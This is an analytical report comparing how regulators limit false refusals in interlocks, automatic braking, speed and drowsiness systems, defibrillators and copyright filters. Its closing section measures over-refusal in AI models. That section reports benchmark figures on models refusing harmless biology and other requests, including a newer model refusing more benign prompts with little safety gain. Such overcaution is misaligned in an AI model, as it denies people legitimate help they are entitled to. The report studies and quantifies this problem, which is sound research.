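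Twenty trials cannot show that false refusals are rare. A device that wrongly blocked one sober driver in 100 would pass the zero-alcohol test about 82% of the time. The specifications require repeating the test after 37 days to check that the calibration holds, but the same device would pass both rounds about two-thirds of the time.

NHTSA chose 0.008 and 0.032 because each is two standard deviations from the set point, which implies a standard deviation of 0.006. If readings followed a bell curve with that spread, a driver with no alcohol on their breath would fail about once in 2,300 tests. That estimate covers only random variation in tests using clean artificial breath.

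Two further tests cover cigarette smoke and acetone, which can appear on the breath of people with diabetes. In the smoke test, a sober smoker finishes half a cigarette, waits a minute or as long as the manufacturer's instructions say, and blows into the interlock. In the acetone test, the tester adds acetone to a sample at 0.008. The car must start in all three trials of each test. None of the 16 conformance tests uses mouthwash or food.

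In March 2015 NHTSA corrected some errors and proposed other changes, but did not change these concentrations or permitted failures. NHTSA's *Model Specifications* page lists no later revision for interlocks. It also lists no approved interlock models, although the agency keeps such lists for police breath testers. The specifications are voluntary, and each state decides which devices to accept.

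### Re-arrests during and after the interlock period

Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of interlock programmes, most of which compared drivers who had interlocks with offenders whose licences were suspended. The table shows relative risks of re-arrest for drunk driving, where 0.25 means a quarter of the comparison group's risk.

| Evidence | While fitted | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nine studies of drivers with interlocks (median) | 0.25 | 0.93 |
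| New Mexico, repeat offenders | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| New Mexico, first offenders | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Randomised trial | 0.36 | 1.33 |

The interlock groups differed from typical offenders. In several studies they were older or had higher incomes, which might make re-arrest less likely, but in others they had more or worse offences. In a Swedish programme, none of the 171 participants was re-arrested, compared with 4.4% of non-participants a year, but the result excluded people expelled from the programme for not following their alcohol treatment plan.

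A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who enters the programme, so the groups should be alike on average. In the one trial the review found, only 64% of the offenders assigned to the programme had an interlock installed, yet re-arrests across the whole group fell by 64%. If those who never installed one behaved like the comparison group, almost nobody with an interlock was re-arrested. But because the trial was small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 79%.

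Comparing the same drivers before and after the interlock is removed also helps, because their age, income and history stay the same. Their re-arrests rose sharply after removal, and differences between drivers who chose to install an interlock and those who didn't can't easily explain that rise. However, the monthly inspections usually end when the interlock is removed, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the device from that of supervision.

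Outside reviewers have been more cautious. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, an assessment of systematic reviews, rated the review by Elder and colleagues at high risk of bias and called interlocks "possibly beneficial". It also noted that the effect was large and consistent across studies.

The evidence on crashes is weaker. In Quebec, repeat offenders with interlocks had about half as many single-vehicle crashes at night, which researchers use as a stand-in for drunk-driving crashes, but the difference could have been due to chance. First offenders showed no reduction. Drivers with interlocks had two to three and a half times as many total crashes as suspended drivers, probably because they could drive legally and so drove more. In California, drivers with interlocks also crashed more than the comparison group, but about as often as the general population.

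### Deaths under all-offender laws

State laws provide a larger test. Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2018), in *State Alcohol Ignition Interlock Laws and Fatal Crashes*, compared states over time, using drivers in fatal crashes that involved no impaired driver to account for other changes in road safety. Laws requiring interlocks for all offenders were associated with 16% fewer drivers at 0.08 or above in fatal crashes. A later study with the same title extended the data from 2014 to 2019 and found a 26% reduction.

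Other researchers have found smaller effects. Medical Xpress' *Ignition interlock laws reduce alcohol-involved fatal crashes* (2017) reports a study from Johns Hopkins and the Colorado School of Public Health that linked all-offender laws to a 7% lower rate of fatal crashes involving a driver over the limit. A third group, cited in the review *Motor Vehicle Safety*, found 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths, or 0.8 fewer per 100,000 people (margin of error 0.1 to 1.5).

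The devices alone probably could not produce a 26% reduction. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35% to 40% of drinking drivers who die in crashes have a previous drunk-driving offence. Voas estimates that about 20% of offenders install an interlock, and that it cuts reoffending by 64%. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction of about 5%, which is too high because many of those offences would be years old and an interlock order often lasts only six months.

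The rest would have to come from higher installation rates under the new laws, from deterrence, or from other differences between the states. IIHS suggests that a well-publicised law may discourage people who have never been arrested from driving drunk. States that pass such laws may also police drunk driving more heavily, and a comparison of states cannot fully rule this out.

### False failures and their penalties

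Alcohol left in the mouth by mouthwash or food can make a sober driver fail an interlock test. Drivers can usually prevent this by rinsing with water and waiting, and interlock users have a strong incentive to learn this.

Faulty or poorly chosen sensors also cause false refusals. In comments on the 2013 specifications, the association of state motor vehicle administrators warned that devices that react to substances other than alcohol are prone to "false positives and unwarranted lockouts". NHTSA agreed that many false positives would be undesirable but declined to require fuel-cell sensors because it wanted to regulate performance rather than design.

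Nobody appears to have published a national rate of false failures, or the share of failed tests that drivers pass on a second attempt. Interlocks already collect much of the data needed, because the specifications require them to log the time and alcohol reading of every attempt to start the car. The body removes alcohol at roughly 0.015 an hour, so a driver at 0.08 needs about four hours to fall below 0.02. If the log shows 0.08 and then zero 15 minutes later, either the first reading was wrong or somebody else gave the second sample, and a camera could show which.

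Voas found indirect evidence that many failures are real. Among 19,959 first offenders in Florida, those with more lockouts during their six months on the interlock were more likely to be re-arrested afterward. Purely random errors would not predict re-arrest, but the same pattern would appear if, say, a third of the failures were false and the rest were due to drinking.

Lockouts also become less frequent the longer drivers have the device. They may be learning to avoid alcohol before driving, or to avoid mouthwash. They do not seem to drink less overall. In a Canadian study of 300 offenders, six biological markers of alcohol use showed no change in total consumption between installation and removal.

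A false failure can delay a convicted driver by much more than a few minutes. In Florida, three or more violations could extend a first offender's time on the interlock from six months to as many as 12. Some other states require the last few months to be free of lockouts. MADD's *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) lists 21 states that do not require every offender to prove compliance before getting a regular licence, so the other 29 do.

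Under such rules, even a low error rate can lead to penalties for many sober drivers. Suppose a sober driver takes 900 tests in six months, one at the start of each trip and one during it, and each test has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false failure. If every failure counted as a violation, the driver would have about a 6% chance of reaching three violations. The driver would have about a 36% chance of breaking a rule that allowed no failures in the last three months. An interlock with that error rate would still have a 96% chance of passing NHTSA's zero-alcohol tests.

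Programmes can reduce this harm by treating a failed test as a violation only if the driver also fails a second test soon after. The wait has to be long enough for mouth alcohol to clear but too short for a drunk driver to sober up.

### The claim of 5.7 million stopped attempts

MADD says that interlocks stopped 5,695,274 attempts to drive drunk between December 2006 and the end of 2025, including 336,883 in 2025. The figures come from interlock manufacturers and cover readings of 0.08 or higher. At a threshold of 0.02, MADD counts 2,656,155 stops in 2025 and more than 44 million since 2006.

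MADD's totals do not show how many separate occasions these stops represent. A drunk driver who fails, waits out the lockout and fails twice more could be counted three times. The totals also do not show what drivers did next. They may have gone to bed, taken a different car or found someone else to blow into the interlock. Some may have blown only to check whether they were sober enough, and not intended to drive if they failed.

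The count can include false failures as well as real ones. Random measurement error would almost never give a sober driver a reading of 0.08, so false failures in the higher category would come mainly from mouth alcohol and faulty devices. In the lower category, random error also matters when a driver's alcohol level is near the set point.

In its comments to NHTSA, the manufacturer LifeSafer estimated that interlock users took between 500,000 and more than a million retests a day. If one retest in 1,000 were a false failure, there would be roughly 180,000 to 365,000 false failures a year, equal to 7% to 14% of all the stops that MADD counted in 2025. The true rate of false failures could be much lower or higher.

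Changes in the data may also reflect how companies report. New Hampshire's count of readings at 0.08 or above rose from 1,173 in 2023 to 5,048 in 2024, then fell to 1,006 in 2025. Drunk driving by interlock users is unlikely to have quadrupled for a single year.

The count may also understate the benefit, because it leaves out people who drank and did not try to start the car, knowing the interlock would block them. It is therefore better evidence that convicted drivers often fail the test than of how many drunk journeys interlocks prevented. The re-arrest studies provide more direct evidence of prevention.

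AAA's *All Offender Ignition Interlocks* (2026) estimates that all-offender laws in every state could save 716 lives and $9.8092 billion. The dollar figure is exactly $13.7 million per life, so it seems to leave out the cost of the devices and any losses from false failures.

### Circumvention, cost and low installation

NHTSA's specifications include several attempts to fool the device. Testers squeeze air from a plastic bag, bubble it through warm water to imitate breath, and pass an alcoholic sample through a tube of absorbent material. The car must not start in any of these tests. They also hot-wire or push-start the car to check that the log records an engine running without a breath test.

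Driving another car is a much easier way to avoid the interlock. Voas cites a study of New Mexico drivers with interlocks in which 1.9% were re-arrested for drunk driving in a vehicle without one. These arrests accounted for 76% of all re-arrests, so about 0.6% of the drivers were re-arrested in the car with the interlock. Technicians can check for suspiciously low mileage at service visits, but Voas found it unclear what anyone does about it.

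Most offenders never install the device. Participation in the programmes that Elder and colleagues reviewed ranged from under 1% to 64%, with a median of 13%. MADD's *Drunk Driving Attempts Stopped by an Ignition Interlock in 2024* (2026) reports that a lease costs about $3 a day, or roughly $550 for six months, although most states have programmes to help people who cannot afford it.

Cost only partly explains why many offenders do not install interlocks. Many prefer a suspended licence, and research cited by Voas suggests that up to 80% of suspended drivers drive anyway. Others say they have no car. According to MADD, 34 states require interlocks for all offenders who want to drive, but 37 states let at least some offenders wait until the order expires and then get a normal licence. When a court offered electronically monitored house arrest as the alternative, about two-thirds of offenders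 chose the interlock.

### What carries over to drivers without a conviction

Interlocks prevent much repeat drunk driving while they are installed. Drivers' return to drunk driving after removal matters less for a sensor built into every new car, because nobody would remove it when a driver's sentence ended. The rise in total crashes would probably not carry over to built-in sensors either, since it came from comparing interlock users with people who were not allowed to drive.

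An interlock would prevent less drunk driving by an average driver than by a convicted one. Elder and colleagues report that convicted drunk drivers are 4.1 times as likely as the average licensed driver to be in a fatal crash while intoxicated, and they expect an interlock's benefit to be proportional to how often its user would otherwise drive drunk. False refusals would not become less frequent, so if the average driver drove drunk a quarter as often as an offender, the same device would cause about four times as many false refusals for each drunk journey it stopped.

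The usual set point would also be unacceptable for drivers in general. In 2025, 87% of the stops that MADD counted were for readings below 0.08, which are legal for most adult drivers. A court can order a convicted driver not to drink at all before driving, but the 2021 law does not require that of everyone else.

Offenders also have more reason to put up with mistakes. For many of them the alternative is losing their licence, so even an unreliable interlock gives them more freedom. A driver with no conviction can already start the car without a test, so the man coming off his night shift would get nothing in return for learning to hum into a handset, and he might reasonably object to a monthly calibration visit. A passive sensor would avoid the handset, but it would have to stay accurate for years without those visits.

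Unpublished data from interlock programmes may be the most useful evidence for the general public. Manufacturers could remove names from their logs and report how often a high reading clears within minutes, with camera images to confirm who blew. This would show how often mouthwash, food and broken devices stop drivers in ordinary use, though it would not give the error rate of a passive sensor. Regulators could then compare the rates from ordinary use with what they expected from laboratory tests.

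## How regulators write error limits for other devices

NHTSA limits how many times an interlock can fail in a set of 20 trials. For other devices, regulators can instead list situations in which the device must not act, require a minimum share of correct decisions, limit each kind of error separately, or forbid wrongful blocking without setting a numerical limit.

### Scenario tests for automatic braking

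Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. Sometimes it brakes hard for something harmless, which drivers call phantom braking. This is also a false refusal, because the car overrides a driver who wanted to keep going. It can be more dangerous than a car that will not start, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

In 2021, Congress ordered standards for both automatic emergency braking and alcohol detection. NHTSA finished the braking standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* is strict about missed detections. On a test track, the car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly.

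The standard has two scenarios for needless braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car approaches a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. At 0.25 g, a car loses about 9 km/h every second.

NHTSA chose these scenarios because it had seen cars brake needlessly in them and expected them to be difficult. It chose 0.25 g because it is easy to measure and an obvious sign that the car is braking by itself. Volkswagen objected that the tests had no real-world relevance, while another commenter wanted to add a railway crossing. The agency kept the two tests as a minimum and acknowledged that they were "by no means comprehensive".

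The standard's tests take place in daylight on a dry track with no bridges or signs overhead, so a car that braked under every motorway bridge could pass. The standard also doesn't specify how many runs testers must do. If they ran each scenario once with the driver braking and once without, a car that braked needlessly on one approach in ten would have about a 66% chance of passing.

Carmakers warned that the strict collision tests would cause more phantom braking. In one test, the car is following 12 metres behind another at 80 km/h when the leading car brakes. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian argued that to avoid contact, the system would have to predict a collision earlier, when the prediction is less certain. NHTSA itself noted that manufacturers mainly reduce false positives by making their systems less responsive at high speed, which the new tests would discourage.

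In reply, the agency pointed to a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid that avoided every collision with a stopped or slower vehicle, even at the highest test speeds. This shows that a production car can meet most of the limits on missed detections, but not how often the car brakes needlessly on ordinary roads.

NHTSA leaves the remaining cases to defect law. It told carmakers that needless braking is a defect if it creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and that they must work out for themselves what counts as a false positive. Defect law, unlike a scenario test, can deal with a fault that nobody foresaw. In February 2022, the agency opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of needless braking. In April 2024, it upgraded the investigation and widened it to nearly 3 million vehicles.

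That was roughly one complaint for every 6,000 cars at the outset, but complaints do not give an error rate. Most drivers who feel a brief jolt probably do not write to a regulator, and some who do may be describing justified braking. Defect investigations are also slow, and they begin only after drivers have experienced the problem. Once FMVSS 127 applies, drivers will generally not be able to avoid the problem by turning AEB off, because the standard bars an off switch except for police vehicles and situations such as towing.

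No car has yet had to comply. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

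In the proposal, NHTSA attributes the delay to missed detections, but it also asks the public for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Such data would have helped the agency answer the carmakers in 2024. Without the data, it can't tell how much phantom braking the collision tests would cause.

### Minimum accuracy with a right to override

The European Union accepts frequent errors from intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from signs or maps and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car back. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road: urban streets, country roads and motorways.

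The test drive covers 400 km of public road, with at least a quarter of the distance on each road type and at least 15% in darkness. The manufacturer, the testing body and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand. The accuracy requirement applies only to undamaged, visible signs in clear weather. In a separate test, the system must correctly recognise every one of at least three numbered signs within two seconds of passing it.

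The system can therefore be wrong for 40 km of the long drive and still pass. The errors can go in either direction. The system fails to warn a speeding driver if it reads a limit of 30 as 50, and it warns or slows a driver who is within the limit if it reads 50 as 30. A manufacturer could meet the rule even if all its system's errors were of the second kind.

Measuring distance also gives some mistakes far more weight than others. Missing one sign that applies for 20 km of motorway counts as much as missing 100 signs that each apply for 200 metres. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the Commission to count signs as well and to require much higher accuracy, with systems getting the limit right at 99% of signs that show a number and 95% of signs that only imply one, such as the sign at the edge of a town. The final rule for the road test uses distance alone.

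The Commission reasoned that a system should not have to identify speed limits better than an average human driver. Signs may be missing, vandalised or badly placed, and drivers remain responsible for their speed. Drivers can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder. They can also switch the whole system off, although it comes back on the next time they start the car. To limit annoyance, an audible warning must stop within five seconds.

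A 90% requirement is tolerable because drivers have this right to override. If a car enforced the limits it detected, a driver could spend 40 km of a 400 km trip at the wrong speed with no way to correct it.

To learn how drivers respond, the Commission required manufacturers to report how much driving people do with the system off and how often they override it. National authorities had to pass on combined figures in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. These figures can show how often drivers reject the system but not why, because a driver who ignores a false speed limit and one who wants to speed both count as overriding it. Complaints about seat belt interlocks were ambiguous in the same way.

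The EU's rule on drowsiness warnings is even more lenient. These systems infer from steering and lane position that a driver is sleepy, then sound or display a warning. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires a warning by the time the driver reaches level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, which means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". In a simulator test, a system can pass by detecting more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average across the participants. The threshold is five percentage points lower for tests on open roads.

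Alternatively, a system can pass if the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval for its sensitivity is above 20%. The Commission prefers this option because it is meant to ensure the system works for nearly all drivers. It takes the bound to mean that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. However, a confidence interval usually describes uncertainty about an average, not how much individuals differ, so a system could have a good average and still rarely detect drowsiness in some people.

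The manufacturer runs the main test itself, with at least ten participants who typically rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. Ten people are too few to separate good systems from bad ones. If each had one drowsy episode, a system that detects 30% of episodes would have a 15% chance of passing the 40% test, and one that detects 50% would have a 38% chance of failing. The official testing body reviews the manufacturer's results and then runs a test that the manufacturer proposes, in which the system needs to give only one warning to pass.

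The Commission wanted a "realistic and attainable" requirement, and set it low because the technology was immature and drowsiness affects people differently. That is a judgement about what manufacturers could achieve, not about how many undetected drowsy drivers or false warnings the public should accept.

The rule has no numerical limit on false warnings. It defines false positives but leaves them out of the pass criteria, and its only instruction to manufacturers is to avoid or minimise errors. A device that sounded every few minutes would catch every drowsy episode and pass. The validation results also include only people who became drowsy during the test, although alert drivers would reveal most false warnings.

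The man coming off his night shift can mute the warnings until he next starts the car. If false warnings teach him to do this at the start of every drive, he will not hear the system on the morning he is falling asleep. This risk weakens the defence that a false warning does little harm because a driver can ignore or mute it. The Commission did not require manufacturers to report how often drivers mute these warnings, so nobody can easily tell whether drivers form this habit.

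### Separate limits on both errors in defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator is a portable device that a bystander can attach to someone who has collapsed. It analyses the heart's rhythm and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct. If it misses such a rhythm, the bystander cannot give the shock and the patient may die. It can also allow a shock by mistake, which may harm someone who did not need it.

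A defibrillator's sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms for which it advises a shock, so a false refusal lowers its sensitivity. For an alcohol sensor, a false refusal lowers specificity instead.

The American Heart Association, a medical charity, set goals for both errors as these devices were spreading from ambulances to public places. A task force published the goals in *Automatic External Defibrillators for Public Access Defibrillation* (Kerber, Becker and colleagues, 1997). Manufacturers test their software on recordings of heart rhythms that experts have already classified. The table shows the main goals.

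| Heart rhythm | Minimum recordings | Correct decision | Goal | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation (chaotic, with large waves) | 200 | Shock | Above 90% | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (very fast, starting in the lower chambers) | 50 | Shock | Above 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | 100 | No shock | Above 99% | 97% |
| Various other rhythms with a heartbeat | 30 | No shock | Above 95% | 88% |
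| Asystole (no electrical activity) | 100 | No shock | Above 95% | 92% |

The bounds are one-sided, with 90% confidence. If a device correctly identifies 90% of 200 recordings of coarse fibrillation, its true sensitivity is probably at least 87%. The task force stated this bound next to the goal, which shows how much uncertainty a sample of that size leaves. To exceed 99% on 100 recordings of normal rhythm, a device must make no mistakes, but one that wrongly advised a shock for 1% of normal rhythms would still have a 37% chance of passing.

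The goals allow far more false refusals than needless shocks to a normal heart. A device could meet them while refusing to shock almost one in ten people with coarse fibrillation, which is fatal without treatment. Part of the justification is that a refusal need not be final. The rescuer continues chest compressions and the device analyses the rhythm again, typically after two minutes, whereas a shock cannot be undone. But the second analysis may repeat the first mistake if the patient's rhythm is unusual, so analysing again does not necessarily prevent many false refusals.

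Experts disagree about whether a shock helps in some cases, such as fibrillation with very small waves. The task force set no goal for these rhythms and only asked manufacturers to report what their devices do. This keeps disputed cases from distorting the error rates, but it leaves the hardest decisions without a limit.

Each rhythm has its own goal, so the test does not depend on how common each rhythm is, but the number of errors in use does. In *Use of Automated External Defibrillators by a U.S. Airline* (2000), Page and colleagues studied 185 patients whose heart recordings were available. Only 14 had ventricular fibrillation, partly because crews also used the devices to monitor passengers who were ill but had not collapsed. The defibrillators advised a shock for all 14 and for none of the other 171.

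If the specificity had been only 95%, the device would have advised a needless shock for about nine of those 171 people, compared with about two at 99%. The very high goal for normal rhythms therefore matters most when bystanders attach the device to many people who do not need it. The airline's perfect result is reassuring about needless shocks but is weaker evidence about false refusals, because the same kind of lower confidence bound for 14 successes out of 14 is only 85%.

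The goals also apply only to recordings without the interference that chest compressions or a moving vehicle can cause. Rescuers have to stop touching the patient while the device analyses the rhythm, because it may otherwise decide wrongly. The goals don't cover complete failures, such as a flat battery, which prevent a defibrillator from shocking anyone, however accurate its software is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 72,000 reports of defibrillator failures between January 2005 and September 2014. In 2015 it responded by requiring manufacturers to get its approval before sale, which includes a review of how they make the devices.

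### A ban on overblocking without a number

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large video and social media platforms liable for unauthorised uploads unless they have made their "best efforts" to keep out works that the copyright owners have identified to them. In practice, this means the largest platforms use filters that compare each upload with a library of reference files. A filter can recognise a song or a film clip, but it can't reliably detect whether the uploader is quoting, reviewing or mocking it, all of which EU law allows.

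Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty, arguing that it would block lawful speech before anyone could see it. In April 2022, the court agreed that the duty restricts freedom of expression but upheld it because the directive contains enough safeguards (case C-401/19).

The most important safeguard against false refusals is a clause by EU legislators that cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not make lawful uploads unavailable. The court interpreted it strictly. Platforms need only make their best efforts to stop infringement, but they must actually keep lawful content available. The court held that a filter that does not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. It also held that the law cannot require platforms to block uploads if they would have to make their own legal assessment to recognise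 an infringement.

A literal duty to block no lawful uploads would rule out every filter, because all filters make mistakes. The word "adequately" leaves some room for error, but the court did not say how much. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, had proposed in 2021 that false positives should be as rare as possible. He argued that platforms should not use filters for types of work where a significant rate of false positives was unavoidable, but he did not put a number on "significant".

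No authority tests the filters against this rule before platforms use them. Platforms must instead offer a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the decision, and users can also go to court. A user whose parody is blocked can challenge that decision without knowing the filter's overall error rate. But the user has to act, and a video about this week's news may have lost most of its audience by the time the user wins.

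Germany's 2021 law is more precise. It presumes that some small excerpts are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of film or music and up to 160 characters of text. The uploader must use less than half of the original work, combine it with other content, and earn little or nothing from it. A filter can measure the length of a clip much more easily than it can recognise a parody. Platforms must generally leave these short excerpts online while they consider a complaint from the copyright owner, so some clips that infringe copyright will stay up for a while.

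YouTube's first *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) gives an idea of how often copyright filters are wrong. In the first half of 2021, YouTube's matching system and the copyright owners who use it made more than 722 million claims worldwide. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them and won 60% of the disputes, so roughly 2.2 million claims, or 0.3% of the total, were wrongful.

The true share could be much higher, because uploaders may not notice a claim or may be afraid to dispute it. The reported share also isn't a rate of blocked videos, because most copyright owners take the advertising revenue and leave the video up. The figures predate the court's judgment, so they cannot show whether the ban on overblocking made filters more accurate. They do show that a numerical limit would be hard to enforce through complaints, because a platform that made complaining difficult would appear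 to have fewer errors.

### What each form of limit requires

Each kind of limit depends to a different degree on three conditions. The detector has to behave in use as it did in testing. People have to agree on which decisions were wrong. The regulator may also need to know the mix of cases that the device will handle.

| Form of limit | Stable detector | Agreed truth | Known population |
|---|---|---|---|
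| Scenario tests (automatic braking) | Essential, because a few test runs have to predict years of driving. | Needed only for the chosen scenarios, where the right answer is obvious. | Not needed to run the test, but needed to choose scenarios that cover the common errors. |
| Minimum accuracy with an override (speed assistance, drowsiness warnings) | Essential. Manufacturers must keep speed assistance accurate for 14 years, with map updates where needed. | Needed throughout the test. Speed limits are easy to check, but sleepiness often depends on people's own ratings. | Essential, because a different route or group of participants can change the result. |
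| Separate limits on both errors (defibrillators) | Essential, because new software could change either error rate. | Essential for every recording. Disputed rhythms have no goal. | Needed within each type of rhythm. How common each type is matters only for predicting the number of errors in use. |
| Ban on overblocking without a number (upload filters) | Not essential, because users can challenge each decision after a change. | Not needed in advance, but a reviewer or court must be able to settle each dispute. | Not needed for individual complaints, but needed to estimate how many lawful uploads the filter blocks. |

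## Measuring false refusals and missed misuse in AI models

False refusals and missed misuse are hard to measure in AI models because developers update the models often, reviewers disagree about which requests are harmful, and outsiders rarely see the mix of requests that real users send. A single model's measured refusal rate on harmless requests can range from under 1% to almost 30%, depending on which prompts researchers choose and what they count as a refusal.

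### Where a refusal arises

An input filter can stop a request before or while the model answers. The model itself can refuse, or an output filter can withhold a finished answer. To fix a false refusal, a developer has to know which of these caused it.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used the status codes that AI companies send with each reply to distinguish filter blocks from the model's own refusals. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models. One set, the hard part of OR-Bench, consists of requests that look harmful but are labelled harmless. Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of these before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Counting only the model's own refusals would have given a rate of 6.2% instead of 23.6%. Retraining the model could have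 removed only about a quarter of the combined total.

Across all the prompts, filters stopped 794 requests to Opus 5, while other companies' filters stopped 146 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 38 and 19 to two Gemini models. Output filters acted four times in the whole test.

A filter can also block a response after the model has started writing it. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) recorded 305 refusals on one set of specialist medical questions. In 266 cases the system returned no text. In the other 39, the model had produced substantial clinical reasoning before the system blocked the response.

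### Counting refusals

The usual measure is the false refusal rate, also called the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests it refuses. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 12 models that understand audio, using speech that sounds harmful until the background noise explains it. Over-refusal ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5. The study also combines the two rates into one score, which implies that both models refused about 83% of the harmful samples, so Gemini's extra false refusals made it no safer on this test.

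Someone also has to decide which replies count as refusals. The easiest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Jordan compared the results of this method with the verdicts of two AI judges, neither made by the company whose model was being tested. The last row of the table is a new calculation that also counts the filter's blocks.

| Counting method | GPT-5 mini | Claude Opus 5 |
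|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| Both AI judges call the reply a refusal | 20.9% | 11.5% |
| Judged refusals plus filter blocks | 20.9% | 20.7% |

These figures cover all the prompts, including harmful ones, so many of the refusals were correct. By phrase matching, GPT-5 mini refuses almost five times as often as Opus 5, but the two refuse equally often when judges and blocks are included. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway, while Opus 5 tends to refuse in conversational wording that the phrase list misses.

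Researchers still use the simpler method. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), for example, counts any reply that opens with standard refusal wording as a refusal, whatever follows. AI judges also make mistakes, though fewer. Jordan had a person label 100 replies, chosen to include difficult ones. The two AI judges agreed on 89 of these, and their shared label matched the person's on 81. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labeled a reply a refusal when the person had labeled it an answer.

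Refusals are harder to count when a model works through a long task on its own. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes two tests of AI agents on security work. In one, a refusal counts only if the agent failed the task and its last message was a refusal or a filter stepped in. In the other, any refusal along the way counts, even if the agent later found the right answer.

### RefusalBench

The most careful comparison in biology is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models in May 2026. It uses 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, and within each set only the target protein changes. The "benign" version uses a human protein, the "borderline" version uses one from a dangerous organism such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Since no version's task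 is stranger or more difficult than another's, a model that refuses one and answers another must be reacting to the target.

Each model answered every prompt five times. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, told it only that it was a helpful computational biology assistant and should answer as completely as possible. Three AI judges sorted the replies, and none judged a model from its own company. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with openly harmful aims, all of which every model should refuse. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

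| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
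| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Youden's J is the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A perfect system would score 1, and one that refused at random would score 0. Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate, but it refuses benign prompts nearly as often as dual-use ones, so its J is low. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, though it ranks seventh by refusal rate.

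Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the change added false refusals with almost no benefit on this test. False refusal rates also varied widely by task. Claude models refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 84% of those about designing an enzyme.

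In a follow-up test of how system prompt wording affects refusals, Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of the test prompts. An instruction to refuse when in doubt raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from zero to 86.7% and Mistral Large 3's from zero to 35.6%, though some of the new refusals were of dual-use prompts and may have been right. Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 94.4% and 100%, which is consistent with a filter that ignores the system prompt. Unexpectedly, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign requests rose from 41.7% to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher. Businesses that build on a model write their own system prompts, so a published refusal rate may not apply to their product.

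The choice of prompts also affected the refusal rate. With the original system prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the 12 benign prompts in the follow-up, compared with 76.6% of all 47. The smaller set left out two kinds of task that Claude models refuse less often.

Youden's J has its own weakness because it gives a percentage point of either error the same weight. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Opus 4.6 would wrongly refuse about 303 more requests per 1,000 than Grok 4.20 and catch 0.18 more dangerous ones, or roughly 1,650 extra false refusals for each extra catch. A developer who considered missing a dangerous request 2,000 times as bad as a false refusal should prefer Opus 4.6, despite its lower J.

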